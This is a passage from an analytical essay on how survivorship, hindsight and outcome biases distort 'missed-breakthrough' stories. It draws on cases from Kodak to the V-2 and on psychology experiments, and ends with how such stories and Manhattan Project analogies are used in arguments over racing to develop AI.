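Missed-breakthrough stories are prone to survivorship bias because they are about technologies that succeeded, even if the companies or states that rejected them failed. Kodak went bankrupt and Austria-Hungary broke up, but digital cameras and tanks succeeded, so people looked back to see who had turned them down. Denrell and Balázs Kovács found a similar problem in 2008 in research on how business practices spread. Scholars who study only the practices that became popular can find patterns that come purely from their choice of cases.

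### A ministry that is right 95 times in 100

Suppose a war ministry refuses 100 inventions over several decades. Ninety-five don't work, and any rival that tries one wastes its money. The other five work, and rivals gain from them. Judged by results, the ministry was right 95 times in 100.

Fifty years later, people remember only the refused inventions that became important:

- blunders among all refusals: 5 out of 100, or 5%
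- blunders among remembered refusals: 5 out of 5, or 100%

Even if a historian confirmed every detail of the five stories in the archives, the stories would not show that the ministry was hopeless at judging inventions. They would be the same whether it had refused only five inventions and been wrong each time, or refused 5,000 and been wrong about five.

However, being right 95 times in 100 doesn't make refusal a good policy, because a blunder may cost far more than a correct refusal saves. Suppose that taking up each invention costs £1 million and that each success is worth £50 million. Accepting all 100 would then bring a profit of

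5 × £50 million − 100 × £1 million = £150 million

At these costs, accepting everything is worthwhile if a success is worth more than £20 million. People who tell missed-breakthrough stories could fairly argue that some technologies are valuable enough to justify many failures. But they would need to know how often refused technologies fail, what it costs to try them and what a success is worth, and the stories don't include this information. A ministry can also choose something between accepting everything and refusing everything, such as paying for a small trial, as Austria-Hungary could have done with Burstyn's motor gun.

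### How missing failures mislead learners

Denrell analysed this kind of error formally in a 2003 paper, *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Managers learn by watching other organisations, but they can watch only those that still exist, and books and the press concentrate on the most successful of these. He showed that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among survivors even if it has no effect on average across all the organisations that tried it.

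An example with invented numbers shows how. Two groups of firms have the same average performance, which we can set at zero. The cautious firms' results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, meaning that most of them fall within 1 of the average. The risk-takers' results are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3. Any firm that scores below −1 closes, and observers forget it. The average score of the firms that remain is

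σ × φ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)), with a = −1 ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation, φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve that lies below a. This gives:

| | Cautious firms | Risk-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all firms | 0 | 0 |
| Share that survive | 84% | 63% |
| Average of survivors | 0.29 | 1.80 |

Taking risks did not improve firms' performance on average, and it more than doubled their chance of closing. Someone who saw only the survivors would think it made firms perform about six times better.

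Denrell also concludes that concentrating resources on one bet will look better than spreading them when only survivors are studied. Racing is often a bet of this kind, so admired examples of countries that bet heavily on one technology and won may make racing look better than it is, because they leave out countries that did the same and lost.

Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win over sceptics. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since a persuasive person with a bad idea can lose a lot of other people's money.

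Popular business books show that the usual examples can be a weak basis for lessons. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) looked at 209 firms that nine such books had used as case studies. Only 9 of the firms had earned significantly better returns on their assets over time than comparable firms. Some of the 209 were included as bad examples, but luck could explain the results of the large majority.

Knowing that examples were selected may not stop people from being misled by them. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed one group of participants five very successful start-ups, each with a founder who had graduated from college. A second group saw the same companies, each with a founder who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Participants then bet on whether a graduate's or a dropout's new company was more likely to reach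 a value of a billion dollars, with a $1 bonus if their choice succeeded. The analysis covered the 1,317 people who had correctly answered questions about how one-sided the examples were. Of those who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much people's beliefs changed, because participants had to choose a side and many had no strong opinion beforehand. Yet most said they were at least fairly confident in their bets, and many made up reasons for them, writing that graduates were persistent or that dropouts were creative.

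Lifchits and colleagues also explain when a sample made up only of successes can be informative. If the sample is representative and a feature is more common in it than in the whole population, the feature is associated with success. Applying this to refusals requires comparing how often officials refused technologies that later succeeded with how often they refused technologies in general, and a list of famous blunders includes neither rate. If officials refused 60% of the successes but 95% of all technologies, they were sorting good from bad fairly well, even though they turned down most of the good ones.

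### The theory of disruption and its 77 cases

Christensen's theory of disruption, which Lucas and Goh applied to Kodak, is close to a general version of the missed-breakthrough story, in which newcomers overtake well-run companies by selling simpler, cheaper products. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books on disruption, the second co-written with Michael Raynor, and asked experts on each industry whether events had matched four elements of the theory. King and Baatartogtokh didn't mention the theory until the end of each interview.

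| Element of the theory | Cases that matched, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| They floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Christensen and Raynor chose 77 cases, not including Kodak, to illustrate the theory of disruptive innovation, but only 9% of them fitted it completely. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, acknowledges that the sample isn't random, but points out that the selection should have favoured the theory.

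The total is low largely because cases counted only if products exceeded customers' needs, which a missed-breakthrough story doesn't require. Such a story requires only that a firm could have responded, didn't, and suffered for it. The published totals imply that between 18 (47 + 48 − 77) and 47 of the 77 cases had both the missed response and the harm, so between 23% and 61% of these hand-picked examples fit the simpler story. In many of the others, the loser had no good response available. Post offices lacked both the skills and the freedom over prices and labour to compete with AOL in email, and accreditation rules limited how much teaching American law schools could move online.

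In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015), the economist Joshua Gans objected to the count. He would drop the 24 cases in which established firms weren't improving their products, because the theory is about well-managed companies, and he considers the point about customers' needs secondary. In between 24 and 48 of the remaining 53 cases, the established firm ended up floundering, a much better result for the theory than 7 out of 77. But Gans would also require a devastating blow, not just a loss of market share, which would lower the number again.

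One of the study's authors replied to Gans that overshooting customers' needs was central to Christensen's explanation, because it gave newcomers their opening. The reply is fair if the aim is to test what Christensen wrote, but Gans's version is more useful for judging whether companies often lose by neglecting new technology.

In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) defend the theory of disruptive innovation partly by citing its record of predictions. Forecasts in a 2004 book matched events in four of six industries. Researchers who didn't know the results also used the theory to predict which of 48 new ventures at Intel would survive, and did significantly better than chance. Business students predicted better after a short lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues admit that the samples were small and that survival is a crude measure of success.

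Only about 10% of the 48 ventures survived, even though Intel, a leading technology company, had chosen to fund them. A sceptic who had dismissed them all would have been right about nine times in ten. Most new ventures fail, although the theory may help someone find the exceptions.

Supporters of disruption theory have also raised false alarms. In the 1990s Christensen and a colleague warned that disk drive makers were ignoring a new 1.8-inch format. When Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they told him he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". The 1.8-inch drives sold for some years in portable music players, but larger formats kept most of the business, and by 2015 nobody made the smaller drives. King and Baatartogtokh conclude that the theory is worth keeping as "a warning rather than a prediction", which also seems to be a reasonable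 way to treat missed-breakthrough stories.

### Does it pay to be first?

People who argue for racing assume that being first is valuable. Early research on consumer and industrial products seemed to support this, finding that pioneers held about 29% of their markets on average. But the main databases included only surviving firms and relied on those firms to report whether they were pioneers. In one database, 52% of businesses said they were among their market's pioneers.

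Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used books and magazines from the time each product appeared to identify the first firm to sell it. Of the pioneers in 36 product categories, 17 (47%) had failed and only four were still market leaders. The average market share was 10% for all 36 pioneers and 19% for the survivors alone, so leaving out the failures nearly doubled the apparent reward for being first.

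People also mistake successful firms for pioneers. MITS sold personal computers before Apple, and about 30 manufacturers were making copying machines when Xerox entered the market, yet many people believe Apple and Xerox were first. The firms that led while a market was growing fast had typically entered 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8% of them failed.

Golder and Tellis's sample has its own survivorship bias, because it includes only product categories that became established. It leaves out pioneers whose ideas came to nothing, so the true failure rate is probably higher. A company that enters the dishwasher market late faces less danger than a country whose enemy has a decisive new weapon, so the study can't show that coming second is safe in war. It does show how much counting failed pioneers can change an estimate of the value of being first.

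### Expensive bets on new technology

In the V-2, Germany had a weapon that no rival could match. The first rockets hit Paris and London in September 1944, and no defence could stop one in flight. Germany fired about 3,000, each with a warhead of about a tonne, so all of them together delivered some 3,000 tonnes. In a single raid on Dortmund in March 1945, British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons. At a total cost of about 2 billion marks, each rocket fired had cost

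2,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 670,000 marks

The V-2s killed perhaps 5,000 people, by common estimates, far fewer than died among the prisoners forced to build them.

Albert Speer later called his support for the V-2 rocket one of his most serious mistakes, and thought Germany should have built anti-aircraft missiles instead. He was writing with hindsight, and those missiles were unproven too. But anyone in 1943 could have worked out that a one-tonne warhead that often missed its target by miles would do little military damage. Rocket technology later became very important, but Germany's enemies gained the most from its head start. The United States and the Soviet Union captured rockets and engineers in 1945 and built their own missile programmes partly on German work.

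Nuclear-powered aircraft never worked. The US Army Air Forces began studying them in 1946, hoping that a reactor-powered bomber could stay in the air for days. The hard part was shielding the crew from radiation without making the aircraft too heavy to be useful. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground in Idaho, and a converted bomber carried a small working reactor on 47 flights, but the reactor never powered the aircraft.

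In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. President Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for this, and the aircraft turned out to have ordinary engines. Supporters of the American nuclear aircraft programme nevertheless used the report to ask for more money. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote". Some early research was reasonable, since nobody knew how heavy the shielding would have to be. But by the late 1950s, long-range missiles and refuelling in flight had removed much of the need for such an aircraft.

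Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest of these cases to current arguments about AI. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic, understand speech and translate languages. The next year, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Western governments started their own programmes, partly in response. The American programme, Strategic Computing, cost about $1 billion over a decade. Britain's Alvey programme cost about £350 million, shared between government and industry, and the European Community began a larger one, ESPRIT.

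Japan spent roughly $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, less than half as much as the United States spent on Strategic Computing alone. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but few people wanted them because ordinary commercial machines were improving so quickly. In 1992 the project offered its software free to anyone. It had not produced the conversational machines its founders had promised, and American companies still led the industry.

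Some of the Western money paid for useful research, including Strategic Computing's work on parallel computers and speech recognition. Someone in favour of racing could say that a false alarm had produced good research, but governments could have funded that research on its merits. Fear of Japan also encouraged them to promise quick, showy results, such as a self-driving military vehicle that never became practical.

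### The missile gap

Alarm about a rival can be wrong even when the technology works. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and many American experts came to believe it would soon have far more of them than the United States. Some feared it could then destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes Daniel Ellsberg on what intelligence officers found in 1961. He wrote that the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs", while the United States had about forty. The declassified intelligence estimate from September 1961 gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so his figure may be lower than what officials believed at the time. Either way, the Soviet Union was not ahead. The Army and Navy had earlier doubted that it was, but the Air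 Force's higher estimates got more attention.

The article argues that the American sprint hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to decide how to answer a reported attack. This overstates the missile gap's role. The United States had made ICBMs a top priority by 1955, before the scare, and the Soviet Union was clearly developing them too. The scare more likely affected how many missiles America built and how fast. Even after the 1961 estimate corrected the mistake, the Kennedy administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

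### When the alarm was right

In 1934 British officials worried that German bombers would devastate London and that nothing could stop them. Germany was secretly building an air force, which it announced the following March. The Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew, partly because of rumours about a German "death ray". He answered that they couldn't, but that they might reveal where an aircraft was.

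On 26 February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and a colleague detected a bomber about eight miles away, using a BBC transmitter and a receiver in a van. The Air Ministry had insisted on this test before it would fund further work. It then moved quickly, and when war began in September 1939 about 20 radar stations covered the eastern and southern approaches to Britain. In 1940 the stations let the air force send up fighters when raids were coming, without wearing out its pilots on constant patrols.

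Radar is a strong example for people who want governments to act early, because the threat was real, waiting could have been disastrous, and the technology worked. The alarm was still partly wrong, because the death ray did not exist and bombing killed far fewer people than officials expected. Britain avoided a large mistake by running a cheap experiment before it spent heavily.

Governments have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had been much closer in 1944, when they advised that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

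### How critics of racing choose their cases

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article relies mainly on the missile gap and the feared German bomb, two cases in which the rival turned out to be far behind. It concedes that not all sprints for new military technologies are mistaken. But two false alarms can't show that alarms are usually false, and a reader who saw only radar and the Soviet bomb would conclude the opposite. Five blunders likewise can't show that refusals are usually wrong.

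The V-2, the nuclear aircraft and the Fifth Generation project are also hand-picked. They show that expensive bets on new technology can fail, but not how often. Surviving records may make such failures look more common than they are, because a cancelled billion-dollar programme leaves behind hearings, budgets and public complaints. A proper count would list alarms raised before anyone knew which were true, then note for each what the rival was doing, what the response cost and what it achieved.

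People who refuse technologies face their own bias, which researchers call the hot stove effect. Someone who drops an option after a bad first experience gets no further evidence about it, so they never learn whether they were just unlucky. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) gives the example of a firm that hires fewer people from universities whose graduates have disappointed it. The firm can keep underrating those universities even if it has no prejudice against them.

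Suppose that a new device is exactly as good as the old one on average, and that each trial comes out at +1 or −1 with equal chance. Armies that get −1 give up and go on believing −1. Armies that get +1 try again and average the two results, which gives them either +1 or 0. The average belief across all the armies is then

½ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

The true value is zero, so the armies underrate the device on average, even though each reasoned sensibly from what it saw. The War Office may have made this kind of mistake in 1913, when it told de Mole that it had stopped experimenting with tracks.

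## Experiments on hindsight and historical analogy

Anyone who reads the War Office's 1913 reply to de Mole today knows that tanks worked, but the officials who wrote it did not. Psychologists can measure how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgement by telling only some participants how an event ended.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments of this kind in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and skilled at mountain fighting, and the British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement,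 and a stalemate without one.

One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different one of the four endings as true, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

In one run, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who read, wrongly, that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and each time students who read an ending rated it more likely than those who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False endings had this effect too, so the students weren't simply recognising the truth.

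The shift looks larger when expressed as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a British victory they were:

- without the ending: 33.8 ÷ 66.2 ≈ 0.51
- with the ending: 57.2 ÷ 42.8 ≈ 1.34

Here the odds rose by a factor of about 2.6, and across all 24 comparisons they roughly doubled. They rose most for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand. The successes in missed-breakthrough stories often seemed unlikely beforehand too, so the bias may be fairly strong in those stories.

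Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who had not been told the ending rated the importance of the officers' sharp reverses at 4.28. Those who had read that the British won rated it at 5.78, presumably because the officers now seemed to have learned from the reverses how to win. Similarly, someone who knows that digital cameras replaced film may see Sasson's prototype as the most important fact about Kodak in 1976 and forget how slow and crude it was.

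It can be sensible to raise an estimate after learning the outcome, since a Gurkha victory would be evidence of how well the Gurkhas fought. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The shift was still 9.2 points. In the third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. This is close to what people do when they judge a minister or manager from the past, but the students' task was much easier because they had everything the others had read in front of them.

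### How large hindsight bias is

The second experiment found almost no hindsight effect for a British victory in the Gurkha passage. Students who had read that the British won and tried to ignore it put the probability of that outcome at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who had read no ending. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance.

Attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found the bias. FORRT lists their average effect as 0.60 standard deviations, so the average gap between the groups was 60% of the typical spread in people's answers. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered their study by recording their plan before collecting data. They found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an exploratory analysis combining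 all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12.

The other failure that FORRT lists, from 2024, may be an earlier report of the same Brazilian data. It also covers symptoms of depression and describes its result in almost the same words. If the data are the same, the record is one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants.

The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias has a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's answers follow bell curves, someone who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski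 and Willham, who wrote it, calculated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, and possibly nobody's.

Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so the average effect may be too high for stories about Kodak or the Ottomans. A shift of ten percentage points can make a 20% chance look like 30%, which is too small to explain why someone feels certain that Kodak's managers should have foreseen in 1976 what would happen.

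### Blaming people for bad luck

People can show outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out, even when they know the odds. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 American students read about medical decisions and rated them from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The ratings showed outcome bias in this case and in the cases involving the liver.

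| Operation | Who decided | Rating if it succeeded | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart | patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver | physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver | patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer and colleagues avoided this by showing each of 692 adults only one version of the heart case. Participants rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, a gap two to three times the average for hindsight bias. Even people who said the outcome should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when the patient lived.

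Baron and Hershey also tested choices between gambles and found that people thought less of a choice when the rejected option would have paid off. This result is the most relevant to missed-breakthrough stories, because a war ministry that rejects an invention with a 5% chance of working is in the same position if the invention turns out to work. Even if the teller stated the odds honestly, listeners would probably still think the ministry had been foolish, so outcome bias is probably the more serious problem for these stories.

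### What reduces the bias

According to Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Once people know the ending, they have already reinterpreted the facts to fit it, and telling them to forget the ending doesn't undo that. Fischhoff thinks it might help to reconstruct how things looked at the time.

Asking people for reasons why things could have gone differently works better. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew an experiment's result to consider how they would have explained the opposite result, which reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. In 1988 the psychologist Hal Arkes and his colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's case history and the supposedly correct diagnosis. Those who first had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias.

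The review by Guilbault and colleagues is less encouraging, since the studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects than the others. But this comparison can group useless warnings with better methods, so it doesn't rule out that listing reasons helps. Listing them takes little effort, though documents from the time are even better. Before blaming Kodak's managers, for example, a reader could write down why digital cameras might have remained a laboratory tool until 2010. Sensors might have stayed expensive, or most families might never have bought a computer.

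The surest way to avoid hindsight bias is to judge a decision before learning its outcome. Fischhoff chose obscure events so that his students wouldn't know what had happened. The outcomes for tanks and digital cameras are too well known for that, but a teacher could change the names and describe the invention vaguely enough that students couldn't recognise it. If most of them also rejected it, the original refusal would look much less foolish.

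### How analogies affect opinions

Psychologists have long suspected that hindsight makes people overconfident in their next decision. But Silverstein (2025) knew of no empirical evidence for this when he set out to test it in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*. There is more evidence on how people apply a past case to a new one.

Munich and Vietnam dominate American arguments about war. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and people now cite that agreement to warn against giving in to an aggressor. They cite Vietnam to warn against getting involved.

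In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant details could bring a particular war to mind. He gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. In one version refugees fled in railway boxcars, which recalled the Second World War, and in the other they fled in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response.

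Gilovich found a similar effect among experts. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Both groups were very small, so the experiments show that the effect can happen but not how large it usually is.

Larger experiments have found weaker effects when people read an explicit lesson from history. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had led to the Second World War or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. If participants applied the lesson, those who had read about Munich would expect more trouble from a conciliatory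 policy, and those who had read about Versailles would expect more from a tough one. Neither 132 mostly Belgian students nor 392 British adults showed this pattern overall, though less informed people leaned towards it. Better-informed people tended to disregard the lesson.

In a third experiment, 361 people read one of two accounts of the American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998, which said either that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or that they had prevented a worse attack. Ghilani and colleagues report that people who read that the strikes had provoked the attacks expected less success from Italy's part in the war against Islamic State. The difference was about 4 points on a 200-point scale, and the paper's unadjusted averages show the opposite. Across their four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, rising to 0.24 among people who knew relatively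 little about the current situation. If the same is true of AI, missed-breakthrough stories should have the most influence on people who know little about it.

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, found that historical analogies had a clearer effect on support for a leader's policy. They surveyed 4,444 Americans about imaginary crises in 2030. In one, China invaded Taiwan, and the president proposed a strong military response and either gave no reason or compared the invasion to Munich. Across all the crises, an analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy.

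Much of this gain may come from hearing any good reason. When the president cited government experts who had reached the same conclusion, people were about as convinced as they were by the Munich analogy. The analogy was more convincing than an appeal to the president's gut feeling. It also improved people's opinion of the president's personal qualities by 14.2 points, nearly twice as much as it improved their opinion of the policy.

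Two of the smaller results from Blair and colleagues bear on missed-breakthrough stories. They expected past failures to persuade people more than past successes. They described the American intervention in Bosnia either as a success that saved lives or as a failure because it came too late, and found no evidence of a difference. In another test, the president proposed a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites and cited the Vietnam War as a reason not to overthrow its government. This analogy had no significant effect, probably because it argued against one policy without supporting the one he had chosen. Missed-breakthrough stories may be weak arguments for racing for the same reason, since they only warn against refusal.

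None of these crises involved AI, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a story about AI. Players in the 2026 experiment did race to develop AI, but it tested how they responded to falling behind, not to a story.

### Korea, Vietnam and the officials of 1965

Records of real decisions provide a check on laboratory findings. In July 1950, after North Korea invaded the South, President Truman told Congress that appeasement "leads only to further aggression and ultimately to war". Fifteen years later, American officials in turn used Korea as a lesson when deciding what to do in Vietnam.

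The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied those decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992), using declassified papers and interviews with former officials. Because leaders may cite history only to sell a policy, he looked at officials' private messages to each other as well as their public statements. He concluded that analogies did influence their choices, and that the analogy to Korea mattered most.

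His best evidence is the kind of war they chose. Munich was a reason to resist the communists but gave little guidance on how. Korea suggested that the United States could save a friendly government in the south, but also that China might join the war if the Americans pushed too far, as it had in late 1950. In 1965 President Johnson's government increased the bombing of North Vietnam gradually and rejected the much heavier campaign some generals wanted, which fits the Korean lesson well. This isn't proof, because China bordered North Vietnam and had a huge army, so a cautious official could have worried about it without thinking of Korea.

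Even so, Khong's evidence is much better than the evidence for Sachs's claim that a story about Napoleon changed Roosevelt's mind. Khong had many documents by different people, written before anyone knew how the Vietnam War would end.

The documents also show officials arguing about whether the comparisons fitted, which Gilovich's students had little reason to do. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed differences between Vietnam and Korea in a long memorandum. For instance, South Korea had a stable government, and the United States had fought there with United Nations backing. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered in June 1965 with a memorandum on why the French case was different.

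Ball seems wiser now, partly because the United States lost. Rating his reasoning higher for that reason would be outcome bias. The better argument for him is that the differences he listed were real and his colleagues could have checked them in 1964.

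## How the stories are used in arguments about AI

Khong could read what American officials told each other in private about Vietnam, but most of the public evidence on decisions about AI is speeches, essays, company statements and official orders.

### What the tellers want

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used a missed-breakthrough story to make his own staff move faster. At a company meeting in September 2025, he warned that some of Microsoft's biggest businesses might lose relevance. Free Press Journal reports that he compared Microsoft with Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading computer maker that collapsed in the 1990s after failing to move to a simpler and faster kind of processor called RISC.

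DEC adopted RISC late rather than rejecting it. Its managers cancelled an in-house design in 1988, but the company sold RISC workstations from 1989 and released one of the fastest RISC chips of the time in 1992. The delay probably hurt DEC, but cheap personal computers were also taking its customers, and an earlier RISC chip would not have stopped that.

Rwanda's president, Kagame, also wants faster adoption. At an AI summit in Kigali, he warned against Africa "once again playing catch-up". A country can fall behind in a technology it wants because it lacks money or electricity, so his warning doesn't depend on anyone having refused a technology. He also regretted that competition between powerful countries was overshadowing AI, so he was not asking Africa to join their race.

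Al Olama used the Ottoman printing story to argue against overregulation, but other opponents of regulation talk about China's future rather than history. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund raised more than $125 million in a year.

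Aschenbrenner told the graphite story to argue for secrecy, but other writers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same period. Hatz reports that Toby Ord studied how much Soviet spies learned from the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from labs guarded as closely as Los Alamos. If he is right, a lab that postponed its safety work because it expected secrecy to give it time at the end would find its rivals close behind. Ord's example is better than the graphite story because the spies certainly obtained American designs. Still, a small AI team might keep a secret better than a project that employed 125,000 people.

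The historian Niall Ferguson argues for caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) likens the rivalry between the United States and China to the nuclear race that led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, and wants the two countries to agree on arms control for AI. He also borrows a story from another historian, Matthew Lowenstein, in which the losers had not rejected a new technology. American farms had about 20 million horses at their peak between 1910 and 1920, but only 1.6 million in 1974, because engines did the work better. Ferguson finds it quite plausible that he is in the same position as the horses.

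But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals only after the crisis, when each could destroy the other. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. If they are right, the Cold War gives less reason to hope for an early agreement on AI than Ferguson would like.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

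Official calls for speed have cited a famous success rather than a refusal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put its call for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first among its ten most important recommendations. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, on subjects as different as biotechnology and online shopping, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them favoured this one.

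One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, used history to argue for speed, telling Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). The words "can often" make this claim hard to disprove, but Germany was first with the V-2 and gained little from it. Helberg may also have had an interest in the policy, because he advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. He said in the same interview that China was racing towards AGI, but critics soon objected that the commission's long report gave no evidence for this.

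A year later President Trump made the same comparison in support of a different plan. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Genesis Mission is meant to combine the government's scientific data and supercomputers with AI models that help researchers in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Trump gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 suitable problems, and 270 days to try to show a first version of the system working on one of them. The order named no budget and made the work depend on available funding.

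Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* compared the mission with the Moon landings in its headline and reported Trump's comparison of it with the Manhattan Project. The two projects are almost interchangeable in this sort of argument because both stand for a large national effort that worked, though other large efforts, such as the nuclear-powered aircraft, did not.

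Trump also called the Manhattan Project "instrumental to our victory in World War II". Germany had surrendered before the first test, so the claim can apply only to Japan. Historians still disagree about how much the two bombs, the naval blockade and the Soviet attack each contributed to Japan's surrender.

Martin and Halina gave five reasons for doubting the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, and events have since weakened some of them. They objected that no government's AI programme came near the Manhattan Project's cost, about $30 billion in modern money. Companies have now gone far beyond it, even measured against the size of the economy. In an economy of $30 trillion, the Manhattan Project's 0.4% share would be

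0.004 × $30 trillion = $120 billion a year

Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. That is $800 billion to $1.8 trillion a year, or roughly 7 to 15 times as much.

Martin and Halina also argued that a crash programme succeeds when scientists already understand the principles, as physicists did in 1942, and that nobody understands the principles of intelligence. AI companies have made enormous progress anyway, largely by training bigger models on more data.

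Their point about knowing when the work is finished has held up better. After the first atomic test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that they had succeeded. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and added that these systems would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so a government racing to build AGI might not be able to tell when it had succeeded.

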